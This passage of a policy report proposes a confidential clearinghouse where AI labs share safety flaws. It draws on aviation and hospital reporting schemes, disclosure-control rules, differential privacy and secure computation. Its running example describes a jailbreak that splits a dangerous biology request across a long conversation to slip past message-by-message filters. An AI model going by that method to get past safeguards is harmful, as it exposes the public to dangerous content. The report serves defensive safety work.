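| Affected model version | Medium | The name of a public model reveals a weakness in a current product, which a rival's sales staff could exploit. The name of an unreleased model reveals B's plans and carries a high risk. |
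| Compute used | Medium | Computing power is a major cost for a lab and a limit on its capacity. An exact recent figure helps rivals estimate both, while a broad range reveals much less. |
| Release date | High | It reveals a future commercial decision, and rivals could time their own launches and discounts around it. They don't need it to fix the flaw. |
| Price effect | High | It tells competitors what B intends to charge, which is the kind of information at issue in *Banco BPN*. It has no safety use that could justify sharing it. |

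The low rating for the attack pattern has some support in a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, in which the Justice Department and the FTC reasoned that information about cyber threats is typically technical and very different from current or future prices. But the rating covers only competition law, and the attack pattern would do more damage than any other item if it reached the wrong people.

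B can't judge each item entirely on its own, because details that look harmless separately can reveal sensitive information together. The date of the planned fix looks like ordinary technical information, but labs that know B usually updates its filters two weeks before a launch can use it to work out the release date. The other labs only need to know whether a fix exists and how it works, so B can leave the date out.

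## Taking reports in: what is submitted and how it is protected

Lab B can leave the launch date out of its report, but whoever receives the report still learns that B's filter leaks. B will want to know who that person is, how long the clearinghouse keeps B's name and whether a court could demand the file. Two American schemes have long dealt with these questions. The one that collects reports from pilots and other aviation workers protects them mainly by deleting the details that identify them, while the one that collects reports from hospitals relies on a law that keeps the reports out of court.

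### Why NASA collects pilots' mistakes

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. According to NASA's *ASRS*, United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

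The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in spring 1975. It promised not to use reports against the people who sent them, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, a research agency with no power to punish anyone, to receive and process the reports, according to Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which Reynard directed, opened in April 1976 and still receives its funding from the FAA.

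FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe what happens to a report:

1. The reporter writes an account of the event and fills in an identification strip with a name and contact details.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name still attached.
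3. If it describes an urgent hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts an organisation that can fix the problem.
4. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify something.
5. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy.
6. Analysts remove anything else that could identify the people involved, and code the reports that merit further analysis for a public database. NASA destroys the originals.

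The FAA said in 2021 that the system had never had a breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

Reynard distinguishes two kinds of legal protection. Use immunity means that the authority can't use the report against its author. Transactional immunity means that the authority waives the penalty for the act itself, even if it learns of the act another way. ASRS offers both, except for crimes and accidents. To get the waiver, a pilot must have broken the rule inadvertently, in a way that doesn't suggest incompetence, and must have had no violation on record for five years. The pilot must also prove that the report went to NASA within ten days, so pilots can't wait to see whether anyone noticed the violation. Reynard considers use immunity essential but thinks a system could conceivably succeed without the waiver.

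These promises bind the FAA, but an injured passenger can still sue. The passenger's lawyer couldn't learn from NASA who wrote the report, because NASA no longer knows. People must also still file any other reports that the rules require.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, according to NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026), and has collected over 2.3 million in total. It has sent out more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 request to keep collecting the data, estimates that ASRS will receive about 126,000 reports a year. Airlines forward 85% of these from their internal reporting systems. The processing contract costs around $3 million a year, or about $24 a report. An AI clearinghouse would handle far fewer reports, but each would probably cost much more, because someone would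 have to understand and test an attack on a frontier model.

### Why the reports cannot give rates

ASRS received 65,656 reports in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023. Airlines flew much less in 2020, and people's willingness to report may also have changed. The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen and what share of them people report. ASRS measures neither, so the 62% increase doesn't show whether flying became more dangerous.

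According to FAA guidance on the database, the share varies because some people don't know the system exists, some groups are more motivated to report than others, and people may ignore events that seem minor. ASRS also can't check most reports, because its rules bar analysts from contacting anyone but the reporter to verify them. The FAA therefore recommends the reports for finding hazards, but not generally for measuring trends.

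The number of flaws an AI lab submits is not a reliable measure of how many its systems have. Suppose lab A submits 12 flaws in a year and lab C submits 3. If A reports 60% of the flaws it finds and C reports 10%, A found 20 and C found 30. C may also have tested less, and so missed more flaws. A clearinghouse can use submissions to show that an attack exists and how it works, but ranking labs by the number of flaws they submit would penalise those that report more of what they find.

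### The hospital scheme

Congress took a different approach to medical errors in 2005. It let hospitals send reports to a Patient Safety Organization (PSO), which collects them from its member hospitals, analyses what went wrong and advises on prevention. Participation is voluntary. *Patient Safety Organizations and Patient Safety Work Product* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2008) bars health insurers and regulators from becoming PSOs. A unit within a regulator can act as one, but it must store the reports separately and keep them from the rest of the organisation.

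The main attraction for hospitals is a legal privilege that keeps information out of court. The U.S. Code applies it to "patient safety work product", which includes analyses that a hospital prepares for and submits to a PSO, and the PSO's own analyses. With limited exceptions, nobody can obtain this material by subpoena or through discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial. Courts and disciplinary bodies can't admit it as evidence, and it is exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

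The privilege doesn't cover medical charts, bills or anything else that exists separately from the reporting process, even if a copy is sent to a PSO. A patient's lawyer can therefore use the chart to show what happened, but can't read the hospital's later analysis of why. The hospital can also use its original records to meet other reporting duties (Federal Register, 2008). A judge can allow work product to be used in criminal proceedings after reviewing it in private.

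Work product counts as identifiable if its form lets a reader identify a hospital, a patient or the person who reported the event, so deleting names is not enough if other details reveal the source. A PSO can label a de-identified report with a code that lets it find the source again. According to FindLaw's *Nonidentification of patient safety work product*, outsiders must not be able to identify the source from the code, and the PSO can't disclose how the link works. This is more flexible than the ASRS method because a PSO can go back to a hospital months later with a question, but a leak or a court order could also expose the hospital.

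### What happened when hospitals got a privilege

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has evaluated the PSO programme twice. *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019) reported that more than half of acute-care hospitals used a PSO, and that almost all of those hospitals considered it worthwhile. *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) concluded that the programme had failed to produce much learning nationwide.

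Patient safety organizations (PSOs) can pass their reports on to a national database after a contractor removes the identities. Of the 44 PSOs that said they worked with hospitals, only three passed reports on in 2022. The database received 200,110 reports that year, while one PSO told the evaluators that it collects 500,000 a year.

Some hospitals didn't trust the privilege. State courts had interpreted it differently, and state inspectors had sometimes asked for protected material. Hospitals also feared that the health department would see reports in the national database and punish them, although the department has no access to identifiable versions. The department's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (HHS, 2016) was meant to clarify how the protection fits with hospitals' other obligations, but hospitals were still confused nine years later. These findings come from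 interviews with only five PSOs, four hospitals and some experts, so they show that the distrust exists but not how widespread it is.

Besides distrust, another problem was that about half of the 44 PSOs didn't use the standard format that the database requires. Experts also said that the database's analyses were too general to help hospitals much, so PSOs had little reason to pay for converting their data. A safety clearinghouse could fail in the same way if labs sent it detailed warnings and got back only an annual summary.

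Some patient advocates had the opposite complaint, that hospitals may report an event just to hide it from patients. An AI privilege would similarly need to prevent labs from protecting an embarrassing test result by sending it to the clearinghouse.

In March 2026 HHS OIG recorded that the programme had carried out OIG's recommendation to clarify data security and limits on use. OIG's recommendations on coordination with other safety programmes and on newer technology remain open.

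### What a lab could be protected from

The table compares the two schemes with an AI clearinghouse that has only a confidentiality contract with its members.

| Risk | ASRS | PSO | AI clearinghouse with a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty from a regulator | The FAA can't use the report and waives some penalties | The regulator can't use the protected analysis, but it can punish the conduct on other evidence | No protection unless the regulator agrees to it |
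| Private lawsuit | The FAA's promises don't apply, but NASA keeps no names | Courts can't normally order disclosure of the analysis or admit it | A court can order disclosure of whatever the clearinghouse still holds |
| Original business records | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Crimes | NASA forwards the report with the name | A judge can allow limited use | Not protected |
| Duties to report elsewhere | Still apply | Still apply | Still apply |

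A contract binds only the parties that sign it, so the labs would need legislation to create a privilege. A regulator could more easily promise not to use reports in enforcement, as the FAA first did in 1975, and add a formal rule later. Until then, the clearinghouse protects contributors best by collecting little data and deleting it on a fixed schedule. It has to set the schedule in advance, because destroying records after a court asks for them can be an offence.

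### An intake procedure for AI labs

A clearinghouse could borrow most of its procedure from ASRS, with changes for contributors that are companies. Each step can go wrong.

1. *The lab fills in a short form.* Most fields should be fixed choices, with one box for explaining how the flaw works and no general upload button. If the form accepts attachments, a hurried engineer will send the whole internal write-up. If it consists only of tick-boxes, the recipients won't learn enough to fix anything.

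2. *An intake officer checks that the report is in scope.* The officer should judge the subject and leave the importance for later. Reynard writes that ASRS staff could not say in advance which reports were trivial, because several minor ones together sometimes revealed a serious problem. A narrow scope can also exclude useful lessons, such as those from the Hugging Face incident about slow escalation inside a lab. And if the report describes a crime or an incident that the law requires labs to report, the contributor needs to have known beforehand what the clearinghouse would do with it.

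3. *The officer returns or deletes commercial details that recipients don't need.* Someone has to read a launch date to remove it, so the officer should belong to a clean team. It is safer if the lab removes the obvious items before submitting. Copies can survive in email and backups. The officer can also delete too much, for example by removing the only clue to which kinds of model have the flaw.

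4. *The clearinghouse stores identity and content separately.* The report gets a random number, and a different employee keeps the list that connects numbers to labs. This fails if one administrator can open both systems, or if upload times and file names reveal the source. The text may also identify the lab through its style or technical details, which separate storage can't fix.

5. *An analyst calls back with questions.* The keeper of the list can pass on the questions, so that the analyst never learns which lab is answering. A relay is slow, though, and engineers may give away more in conversation than they did on the form. The clearinghouse can partly avoid this by testing the attack itself. A jailbreak can be run again on another model, which is a big advantage over a pilot's memory of a near miss.

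6. *The clearinghouse sends a dated receipt and destroys the link.* After that it can't ask anything more or warn the lab about a breach. PSOs have to notify hospitals when someone gains unauthorised access to their data, which is possible only if they know whose data it is. For an unfixed flaw, the clearinghouse should probably keep the link until the other labs have tested their models, with a firm limit of perhaps 90 days.

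### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

Most proposals for AI flaw reporting concern outside researchers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard report form that would help developers reproduce a flaw and decide how urgent it is. It also proposes legal protection for researchers who report in good faith, and shared infrastructure for sending a report to everyone the flaw may affect. Such infrastructure would have helped with the patchy one-to-one reporting that Gleave describes.

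A clearinghouse could use much the same form for reports from researchers and labs, but the two groups need different protection. A researcher often wants public credit for the discovery and fears a lawsuit from the developer. A lab may fear its rivals, its customers' lawyers and the regulator, and prefer to stay anonymous. The intake system could accept both kinds of report by asking each contributor whether to keep or delete their name.

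The Frontier Model Forum recommends deciding in advance who needs which information. It warns that members may otherwise get many reports they can't use, while a serious one reaches nobody who can act on it. A simple remedy is to require every lab to name a person, and a deputy, who must acknowledge each warning.

Engineers might also want to report without their employer's approval. ASRS accepts reports from individuals, and NASA notes that a company running its own system may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad or puts it at a competitive disadvantage. An AI clearinghouse that accepted reports only from a lab's legal department would have the same weakness. An engineer who reports directly may be breaking a confidentiality agreement or may not know what is commercially sensitive, so direct reports would need legal protection for the individual and stricter screening.

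### Why a lab would submit anything

In the earlier example, a lab that sent a report lost 3 units (*c*) and got 1 back (*r*), so it was better off staying silent. A penalty for silence can change this. If *q* is the probability that someone later discovers the lab knew of the flaw, and *P* is the penalty, the lab is better off reporting when *c* < *r* + *qP*. With a one-in-four chance of discovery, the penalty has to exceed 8 units, because at exactly 8 the two sides are equal: 3 = 1 + 0.25 × 8.

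The FAA's waiver creates a similar incentive, because pilots who report on time escape a penalty they would face if caught without having reported. Regulators could offer AI labs the same incentive through the kind of safe harbour that Kara proposes. The clearinghouse itself could suspend a lab that concealed a serious flaw. But penalties for known flaws also give labs a reason not to look very hard for them, so they work best alongside a separate duty to test.

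Reciprocity is easier to arrange, because the clearinghouse can require labs to contribute reports before they see those of others. A simple quota would encourage labs to split one finding into several reports or submit work they had already published. The clearinghouse could instead count the reports that recipients found useful. It would have to keep this tally separate from the reports and update it only every few months, because an overnight change in a lab's score would reveal which report that lab had submitted. Withholding urgent warnings from a lab that has contributed little would also be dangerous, as the public would bear much of the harm.

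Anonymity makes reporting less risky, but it also removes the reputational reward. The ASRS strip offers a way to recover that reward, because the reporter keeps the proof after NASA has destroyed its own record. Lab B could keep its receipt private until everyone has a fix for the flaw, then show it to a regulator or publish it.

Contributors also want to know that someone read what they sent. ASRS used to send each reporter a letter of thanks, its latest newsletter and, where possible, a personal note from the analyst. Reynard believed most people would stop reporting if they saw no results. A useful reply to B would include how many other labs found the same weakness and whether B's fix worked for them.

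### Lab B's submission

Applying these rules and the earlier legal sorting to B's internal write-up gives a submission like this:

| Field | Treatment | What the clearinghouse stores |
|---|---|---|
| Type of flaw | Kept | A jailbreak that gets past conversation screening, concerning biology |
| How the attack works | Kept | The user splits a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces over a long conversation |
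| Transcripts | Generalised | One shortened example with the biological details removed |
| Failure rate | Generalised | "More than half of attempts" (an invented figure) |
| Affected models | Generalised | Models whose filters judge each message mainly by itself |
| Fix | Kept | A description of the change that lets the filter consider the whole conversation |
| Date of planned fix | Generalised | "A fix exists but is not yet in use" |
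| Computing power used | Deleted | Nothing, unless a recipient needs a rough range to apply the fix |
| Unreleased model and launch date | Deleted | Nothing |
| Expected price increase | Deleted | Nothing |
| Lab and contact person | Kept separately, then deleted | A random report number |

B should remove the deleted items itself, so the clearinghouse never holds them. The original write-up stays in B's own files, where a court can still demand it. B must still report the flaw to any authority the law requires it to notify, whatever it sends to the clearinghouse.

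## Publishing statistics when there are only a few labs

Besides passing on individual reports, a clearinghouse can publish statistics. Every quarter, it might publish the six labs' combined total of confirmed safeguard bypasses, meaning jailbreaks that its analysts have reproduced. Like the number of aviation reports, the total wouldn't show how many flaws exist, but each lab could see whether its own count is unusual for the group.

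Adding figures together usually hides the individual ones, as in a survey of thousands of firms. This works badly with six labs, because each lab knows its own figure and can subtract it from the total.

### How a total reveals its parts

National statistical offices have the same problem when they publish business figures for small industries. They deal with it through statistical disclosure control, a set of methods for releasing data without revealing confidential facts about the people or firms in it. *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer et al., 2025) illustrates the danger with an example about mining. If a region has only one mining company, the region's mining turnover is that company's turnover. If it has two, each can subtract its own turnover from the total to find the other's. If it has four, three of them could pool their figures to find the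 fourth's, and a financial adviser who works for all three could do it alone. In AI, a contractor that tests models for several labs would be in the same position as the adviser.

A total can also reveal a figure approximately. If one company accounts for 99% of a region's mining turnover and 50 tiny companies account for the rest, the total is a very good estimate of the big company's turnover.

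Statistical offices usually assume that anyone trying to work out a firm's figure is a competitor or someone else who knows the industry well. For a safety clearinghouse this is certain, because the main readers are the contributors. They know who takes part and can probably guess who has the most users and therefore the most bypasses.

### Three rules for a safe total

Let *X* be the total and let *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on be the contributions in order of size, starting with the largest. Statistical offices commonly use three rules to decide whether *X* is safe to publish:

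- **Minimum count.** The total is unsafe if fewer than *n* firms contribute. The usual choice is *n* = 3.
- **The (*n*, *k*) dominance rule.** The total is unsafe if the *n* largest contributions make up more than *k*% of it: *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ > (*k*/100) × *X*. A 25% cap on any one firm's share is the (1, 25) rule.
- **The *p*% rule.** The total is unsafe if *X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁.

The *p*% rule is based on what the second-largest firm can work out from a published total. It can subtract its own figure from the total *X* to get *X* − *x*₂, which is an upper limit on the largest firm's figure, *x*₁. This estimate is too high by *X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂, the combined contribution of all the smaller firms, and the rule requires that error to be at least *p*% of *x*₁. No other firm acting alone can get a closer estimate of anyone's figure by subtraction, so a total that is safe from the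 second-largest firm is also safe from the rest.

Suppose that in one quarter the clearinghouse confirms 40 bypasses at lab A, 25 at B, 15 at C, 10 at D, 6 at E and 4 at F, which makes 100 in total. The rules give different answers:

| Rule | Calculation | Result | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum count, *n* = 3 | Six labs contribute | Safe | A firm subtracting its own figure and finding exactly one other firm's |
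| 25% cap | A holds 40 of 100, or 40% | Unsafe | A total that mostly reflects one firm |
| *p*% rule, *p* = 10 | 100 − 40 − 25 = 35, and 10% of 40 is 4 | Safe | The second-largest firm closely estimating the largest firm's figure |

B can work out that A had at most 75 bypasses, which is nearly double the true number. So the total doesn't reveal A's number, even though it breaks the 25% cap from the 1996 US safety zone. The cap also prevents close estimates, but it would often stop six labs of unequal size from publishing anything.

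Looser caps have the opposite problem, because they can allow totals that let one firm closely estimate another's figure. Hundepool and colleagues describe a total of 100,000 in which the two largest firms contribute 50,000 and 49,000. The total easily passes a 90% cap, yet the second firm can work out that the first contributed at most 51,000, only 2% above the true figure. The Agri Stats settlement has the same weakness. Three processors with shares of 70%, 29% and 1% would meet its minimum count and its 70% cap, and the second could estimate the first's share as 71%. A clearinghouse should probably use the *p*% rule, as Hundepool and colleagues recommend. If a competition authority insists on a cap, the clearinghouse can apply both.

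### What insiders already know

The *p*% rule assumes that B knows nothing useful about the smaller labs. In such a small industry, B could learn a good deal from public jailbreak tests, published incident reports and staff who used to work at other labs. The (*p*, *q*) rule extends the *p*% rule to allow for this. If the second-largest lab can already estimate the smaller labs' combined figure to within *q*%, the total is unsafe when *X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/*q*) × *x*₁.

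Suppose B can guess the combined count of C, D, E and F to within 10%. With *p* also at 10, the total that passed comfortably before is now unsafe, because 35 is less than 40. B's guess about the four labs is wrong by at most 3.5 bypasses, so its estimate for A is also wrong by at most 3.5, which is less than 9%. Nobody can measure *q* exactly, but assuming a high value seems unwise for six labs that watch each other closely.

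Following the handbook, the clearinghouse should count companies, not products or subsidiaries, because three contributions from one parent company give that company no protection. It should also keep the value of *p* secret. If B knew that published totals had to pass with *p* = 10, B could lower its upper limit for A from 75 to 68. The clearinghouse can still tell the public which type of rule it applies and give the exact value to a regulator.

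The rules also affect how long the clearinghouse keeps labs' names. It needs each lab's count to apply the rules, so it has to apply them before it destroys the link between labs and reports, or keep a separate tally by lab.

### When two safe totals reveal a third figure

Now suppose lab F leaves the clearinghouse. To allow fair comparisons with later quarters, the staff republish the old quarter's total for the remaining five labs, which is 96. This total also passes the minimum count and the *p*% rule. But anyone with both totals can subtract one from the other and learn that F had 4 bypasses.

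Statisticians call this differencing, and it happens within tables too. In one of the handbook's examples, an economic sector produces goods worth €56,600 million, and two of its three subsectors account for €47,600 million and €8,002 million. Withholding only the third figure doesn't protect it, because anyone can subtract the other two from the total and get €998 million. The statistical office therefore has to withhold one of the other subsectors' figures as well. A clearinghouse would face the same problem if it split its total into biological, cyber and other bypasses and one category came almost entirely from a single lab.

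Rolling totals can reveal a single quarter's figure, a risk that is easy to overlook. If the clearinghouse publishes a total for the past four quarters and updates it every quarter, the change from one total to the next equals the newest quarter's figure minus that of the quarter that dropped out. A reader who knows either figure can calculate the other.

Vadhan (2017) notes that several counts, taken together, can reveal information about individual records. The clearinghouse therefore has to test each new figure against everything it has already released, including figures it sent only to members. If F leaves, it is safest to leave the old series unchanged and start a new one for the remaining five labs. This breaks the series, and the more often labs join or leave, the harder it is to identify trends.

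### Why random noise drowns the result

Differential privacy can address differencing, insiders and coalitions together. *Privacy and the Complexity of Simple Queries* (Ullman, 2013) describes it as a guarantee that no individual's data has a significant influence on the information released. A publisher usually achieves this by adding random noise to each result.

More exactly, take two datasets *D* and *D′* that are the same except that one contributor is missing from *D′*. A method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

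P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ exp(ε) × P(*M*(*D′*) is in *S*),

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. With ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the contributor as without it. A reader can't infer much about whether the contributor took part or what it reported, whatever else the reader knows.

The standard method for publishing a total is to add noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and equal tails on both sides. Its scale is the most that one contributor can change the total, divided by ε, and its standard deviation is √2 times the scale. The amount of noise therefore depends heavily on whether a "contributor" is a single bypass or a whole lab.

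If the clearinghouse adds noise to protect individual bypasses, each record changes the total by 1. With ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is small next to a total of 100. But this noise doesn't protect a lab's count. If the clearinghouse published noisy totals with and without lab F, the difference between them would estimate F's count of 4 with a standard deviation of about 2.

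To protect a whole lab, the clearinghouse must first cap how much any lab can contribute to a total. With a cap of 50, the added noise has a scale of 50 and a standard deviation of about 71. If the true total is 100, the published figure would be wrong by more than 50 over a third of the time, and negative about 7% of the time.

The clearinghouse can adjust the settings, but none of the options is attractive:

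- *A lower cap.* With a cap of 10, the standard deviation falls to 14. But the clearinghouse would then count only 10 bypasses each for A, B and C, and the total before noise would be 50 instead of 100.
- *A higher ε.* Cutting the standard deviation to 10 without lowering the cap requires an ε of about 7. Some results could then be more than a thousand times as likely with a lab's data as without it, so the guarantee would mean little.
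- *More labs.* If labs averaged 17 bypasses each, the clearinghouse would need more than 40 of them for a standard deviation of 71 to be a tenth of the total.

Each further release also weakens the protection. Four quarterly totals, each released with ε = 1, together have a weaker guarantee of ε = 4. Differential privacy suits data from many small contributors, such as the users of one lab's model. With only six labs, the noise needed to protect each one makes the total almost useless.

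### Coarser figures and what they cost

Without noise, the clearinghouse can still publish less precise or less frequent figures.

Bands are the simplest option. If the clearinghouse reports totals in bands such as 51–100 and 101–150, the totals with and without F both appear as 51–100, and nobody can subtract one from the other to find F's count. However, bands hide a rise from 60 to 95 and make a rise from 99 to 101 look large.

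Bands also help with yes-or-no counts, which the rules for totals handle badly. Suppose Lab B wants to know how many other labs have the flaw it reported. If the clearinghouse answers "five", B learns that all its rivals are vulnerable and could use that to win customers. The answer "at least two" would also be true without identifying any lab, but B couldn't tell whether the whole industry has the problem.

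Publishing annual instead of quarterly totals doesn't help them pass the 25% cap or the *p*% rule if each lab's share stays the same all year. It can help when different labs have the most bypasses in different quarters, and it also stops readers from linking a sudden rise to one lab's product launch. But an annual figure may describe models that the labs have already replaced.

Ratios hide the scale of each lab's problem. The clearinghouse could report that labs fixed 80% of bypasses within 30 days, but Lab A would still dominate this figure because it had 40% of the bypasses. If the clearinghouse instead averaged the six labs' rates, each lab would have a weight of one-sixth, which is below 25%, but Lab F's 4 bypasses would then matter as much as Lab A's 40. An average *count* per lab offers no protection, since readers can multiply 16.7 by six to recover the total.

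Suppression means withholding a figure that fails the test. It is safe only if the clearinghouse also withholds any other figures that would let readers calculate the missing one. Even then, readers may infer from the gap that one lab dominates the category. With so few labs, the clearinghouse might have to leave most of a detailed table blank.

Foreign trade statistics had this problem. Hundepool and colleagues explain that the normal rules would have forced statistical offices to withhold a very large part of the tables, so the offices protect only firms that ask for it. A clearinghouse with six members could go further and ask each to sign the kind of waiver that lets a statistical office publish a figure even if it exposes the firm. This is much easier to organise with six firms than with six thousand. But a waiver only settles confidentiality. Competitors can't make an unlawful exchange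 of information lawful by agreeing to it, so the clearinghouse should use waivers for safety figures and never for costs or release plans.

### Adding numbers that nobody reveals

Under all these methods, someone at the clearinghouse sees each lab's figure before publishing the total. Secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods, removes this step by letting several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs to anyone.

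The simplest version is additive secret sharing. Suppose labs A, B and C have 40, 25 and 15 bypasses and want to compute the total. They agree to keep only the last three digits of every sum, so 1,040 counts as 40.

1. Each lab splits its figure into three shares. It picks two of them at random from 0 to 999 and chooses the third so that all three add up to its figure.
2. Each lab keeps one share and sends one to each of the others.
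3. Each lab adds up the three shares it now holds and announces the result.
4. Anyone can add the three announced results to get the total.

| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum, last three digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure | 612 | 307 | 121 | 40 |
| B's figure | 88 | 540 | 397 | 25 |
| C's figure | 450 | 219 | 346 | 15 |
| Announced result | 150 | 66 | 864 | 80 |

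B receives only the number 307 from A. B can't work out A's figure from this, because whatever the figure is, some pair of other shares would fit. But even if the cryptography works perfectly, B and C can together find A's 40 by subtracting their own 25 and 15 from the published total of 80.

The clearinghouse can already count the reports it holds, so this method is more useful for figures that labs would refuse to hand over, such as the number of flaws they found but did not report. If all six labs used it to add up every flaw they had found without revealing their own counts, the clearinghouse could compare the total with the number of reports it had received. This would supply some of the missing information that prevents aviation reports from giving rates. But a lab that hides flaws from the clearinghouse may also leave them out of the total.

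### The Boston wage study

Boston employers have used secure computation for about a decade to measure pay gaps between men and women. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, which the city's mayor set up in 2014, wanted companies to report pay by gender, ethnicity and job level. At first, no outside organisation would risk holding the raw data. Boston University offered to run a system that wouldn't let it see the data. *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* (Lapets, Jansen and colleagues) describes this system.

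Each company types its pay totals into a spreadsheet in a web browser. The software hides each number by combining it with a random mask, and encrypts the mask so that only the council can read it. The university adds up the masked numbers, the council adds up the masks, and together they use the two sums to recover the total. The council never sees an individual masked number. The design is secure if both follow the procedure and don't combine the individual masks with the masked numbers.

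In 2017 the study covered 166,705 employees at 114 companies, about 16% of the Greater Boston workforce. For every dollar that white men earned, white women earned 75 cents, Asian women 71, black women 52 and Hispanic women 49. The gender gap was larger than the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had estimated. Boston University's *The Boston Women’s Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023) reported a large fall in the gap, though the comparison depends partly on which companies take part in each round. Massachusetts has since adopted the platform so employers can meet their legal duty to report pay data, according to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close*.

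Lapets and colleagues give much of the credit to a method simple enough to explain to people without technical training. A lab's lawyers would probably want one too. But the Boston wage study had 114 companies, so a total revealed very little about any one of them. The university's second project is closer to the situation of AI labs. In March 2018, nine companies used a modified version to add up their spending with local minority-owned businesses. One company caused an error by entering a number above the system's limit of about 4.3 billion. The team recovered, but warns that a wrong entry is often impossible to correct because nobody can look at the inputs to find it.

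### MIT's SCRAM platform

Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement (SCRAM) is a closer model for safety data. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built the platform, introduced in *SCRAM* (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020), because companies rarely disclose how hackers got in or how much the attack cost. Seven large companies averaging 50,000 employees took part in the first run, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*, although the team reported six in a later paper.

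The companies encrypted data on their defences, their losses and the failures behind each loss. A central server then used homomorphic encryption to do the calculations without decrypting the data. Every company had to use its own key to unlock the result, so none of the inputs could be opened unless all the companies agreed.

The first run combined 50 incidents. Three kinds of failure each cost the group more than $1 million in total: failing to stop malware, letting attackers communicate through unauthorised ports (network entry points that should be closed), and mismanaging security logs. The port result was the most interesting because every company had said that it blocked such ports. No company could have learned this from its own data, and AI labs might learn from a similar exercise which of their standard safeguards fail most often in practice.

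The team has since worked with larger groups. *Mind the Gap* (Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues) uses data from 25 firms on 22 security measures and on their losses from January 2021 to June 2023. *Municipal cyber risk modeling using cryptographic computing to inform cyber policymaking* (Baral, Reynolds and colleagues) uses the same kinds of data from 83 municipalities. Each participant can privately compare itself with the group. *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (Weitzner, 2024) gives the example of a municipality with average security. Its yearly chance of an incident is 1.6% and the average loss is $157,688, so its expected loss is about $2,500 a year. With security 30% below average, the expected loss rises to about $12,000 a year.

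*Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) describes the platform's original version as a fairly simple prototype that could only count and add, and needed people to enter data by hand on isolated computers. It still presents the work as proof that firms can compute useful statistics on encrypted attack data. Recruitment was also slow at first. Many firms wanted to see the first results before contributing their own data, according to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*. A clearinghouse should expect the same reluctance and might begin with a less sensitive figure, such as how long fixes take.

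### What the cryptography leaves unsolved

Encryption can't make a participant tell the truth. Suppose A adds 50 to its count in a secret sum. The published total is then 150, which misleads the other five labs, and only A can work out that the real total is 100. Honest mistakes cause similar trouble. One firm in SCRAM's first run formatted its data wrongly, and the analysis suffered.

Software can reject impossible values, and Reynolds and colleagues checked each file automatically before it entered the calculation. Such checks catch typing errors, but they miss plausible lies and differences in how labs define a "confirmed bypass". Agri Stats could audit its data because it saw all of it. A clearinghouse that uses secure computation can't see the labs' data, so it would need another check, such as an auditor who visits each lab and compares a sample of its records with its submission.

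Published results can also reveal too much, however well the system hides the inputs. In a master's thesis at MIT, Magrefty (2024) showed that SCRAM's published totals could expose sensitive information about individual participants. The thesis used linear programming, which can find the range of inputs consistent with a set of published results.

Suppose a group reports that three incidents cost $6.03 million in total, that two of them cost between $5,000 and $50,000 each, and that the third cost more than $5 million. The two small incidents together cost between $10,000 and $100,000, so the large one must have cost between $5.93 million and $6.02 million. Anyone who knows which company had the large incident can then work out roughly how much it lost.

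Magrefty found existing privacy methods inadequate for such small groups and proposed two new ones. One clusters similar values and reports only summaries of the clusters. The other turns each number into yes-or-no questions and randomises some of the answers, so that no single answer is reliable but the overall pattern remains.

With only six labs, even randomised answers are hard to use. In a basic version, each lab reports whether it had more than 10 bypasses, giving the true answer three-quarters of the time. If the true number of such labs is three, the estimate has a standard deviation of about two. Magrefty's version is meant to lose less accuracy, but it is still difficult to hide one lab among six.

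Disclosure rules are therefore still needed alongside secure computation. Ideally, the software would apply the *p*% rule inside the calculation and release a total only if it passed. That requires comparing numbers as well as adding them, and the first version of SCRAM could not compare them.

### Secure enclaves and AI oversight

A secure enclave is a more flexible way to run such a calculation because it can run ordinary programs. It is a protected part of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the company operating the computer can't read it. The enclave also produces an attestation, a signed record of exactly which software it is running, which participants check before they send any data. If they have approved the software and trust the chip, they can be confident that the enclave will do only what they agreed to. It could add up the labs' figures, apply all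 the disclosure rules, release the total and delete the rest.

AI researchers have mainly used enclaves to test models. The developer wants to keep the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) secret, and the tester wants to keep the questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls this kind of double-blind testing the ideal.

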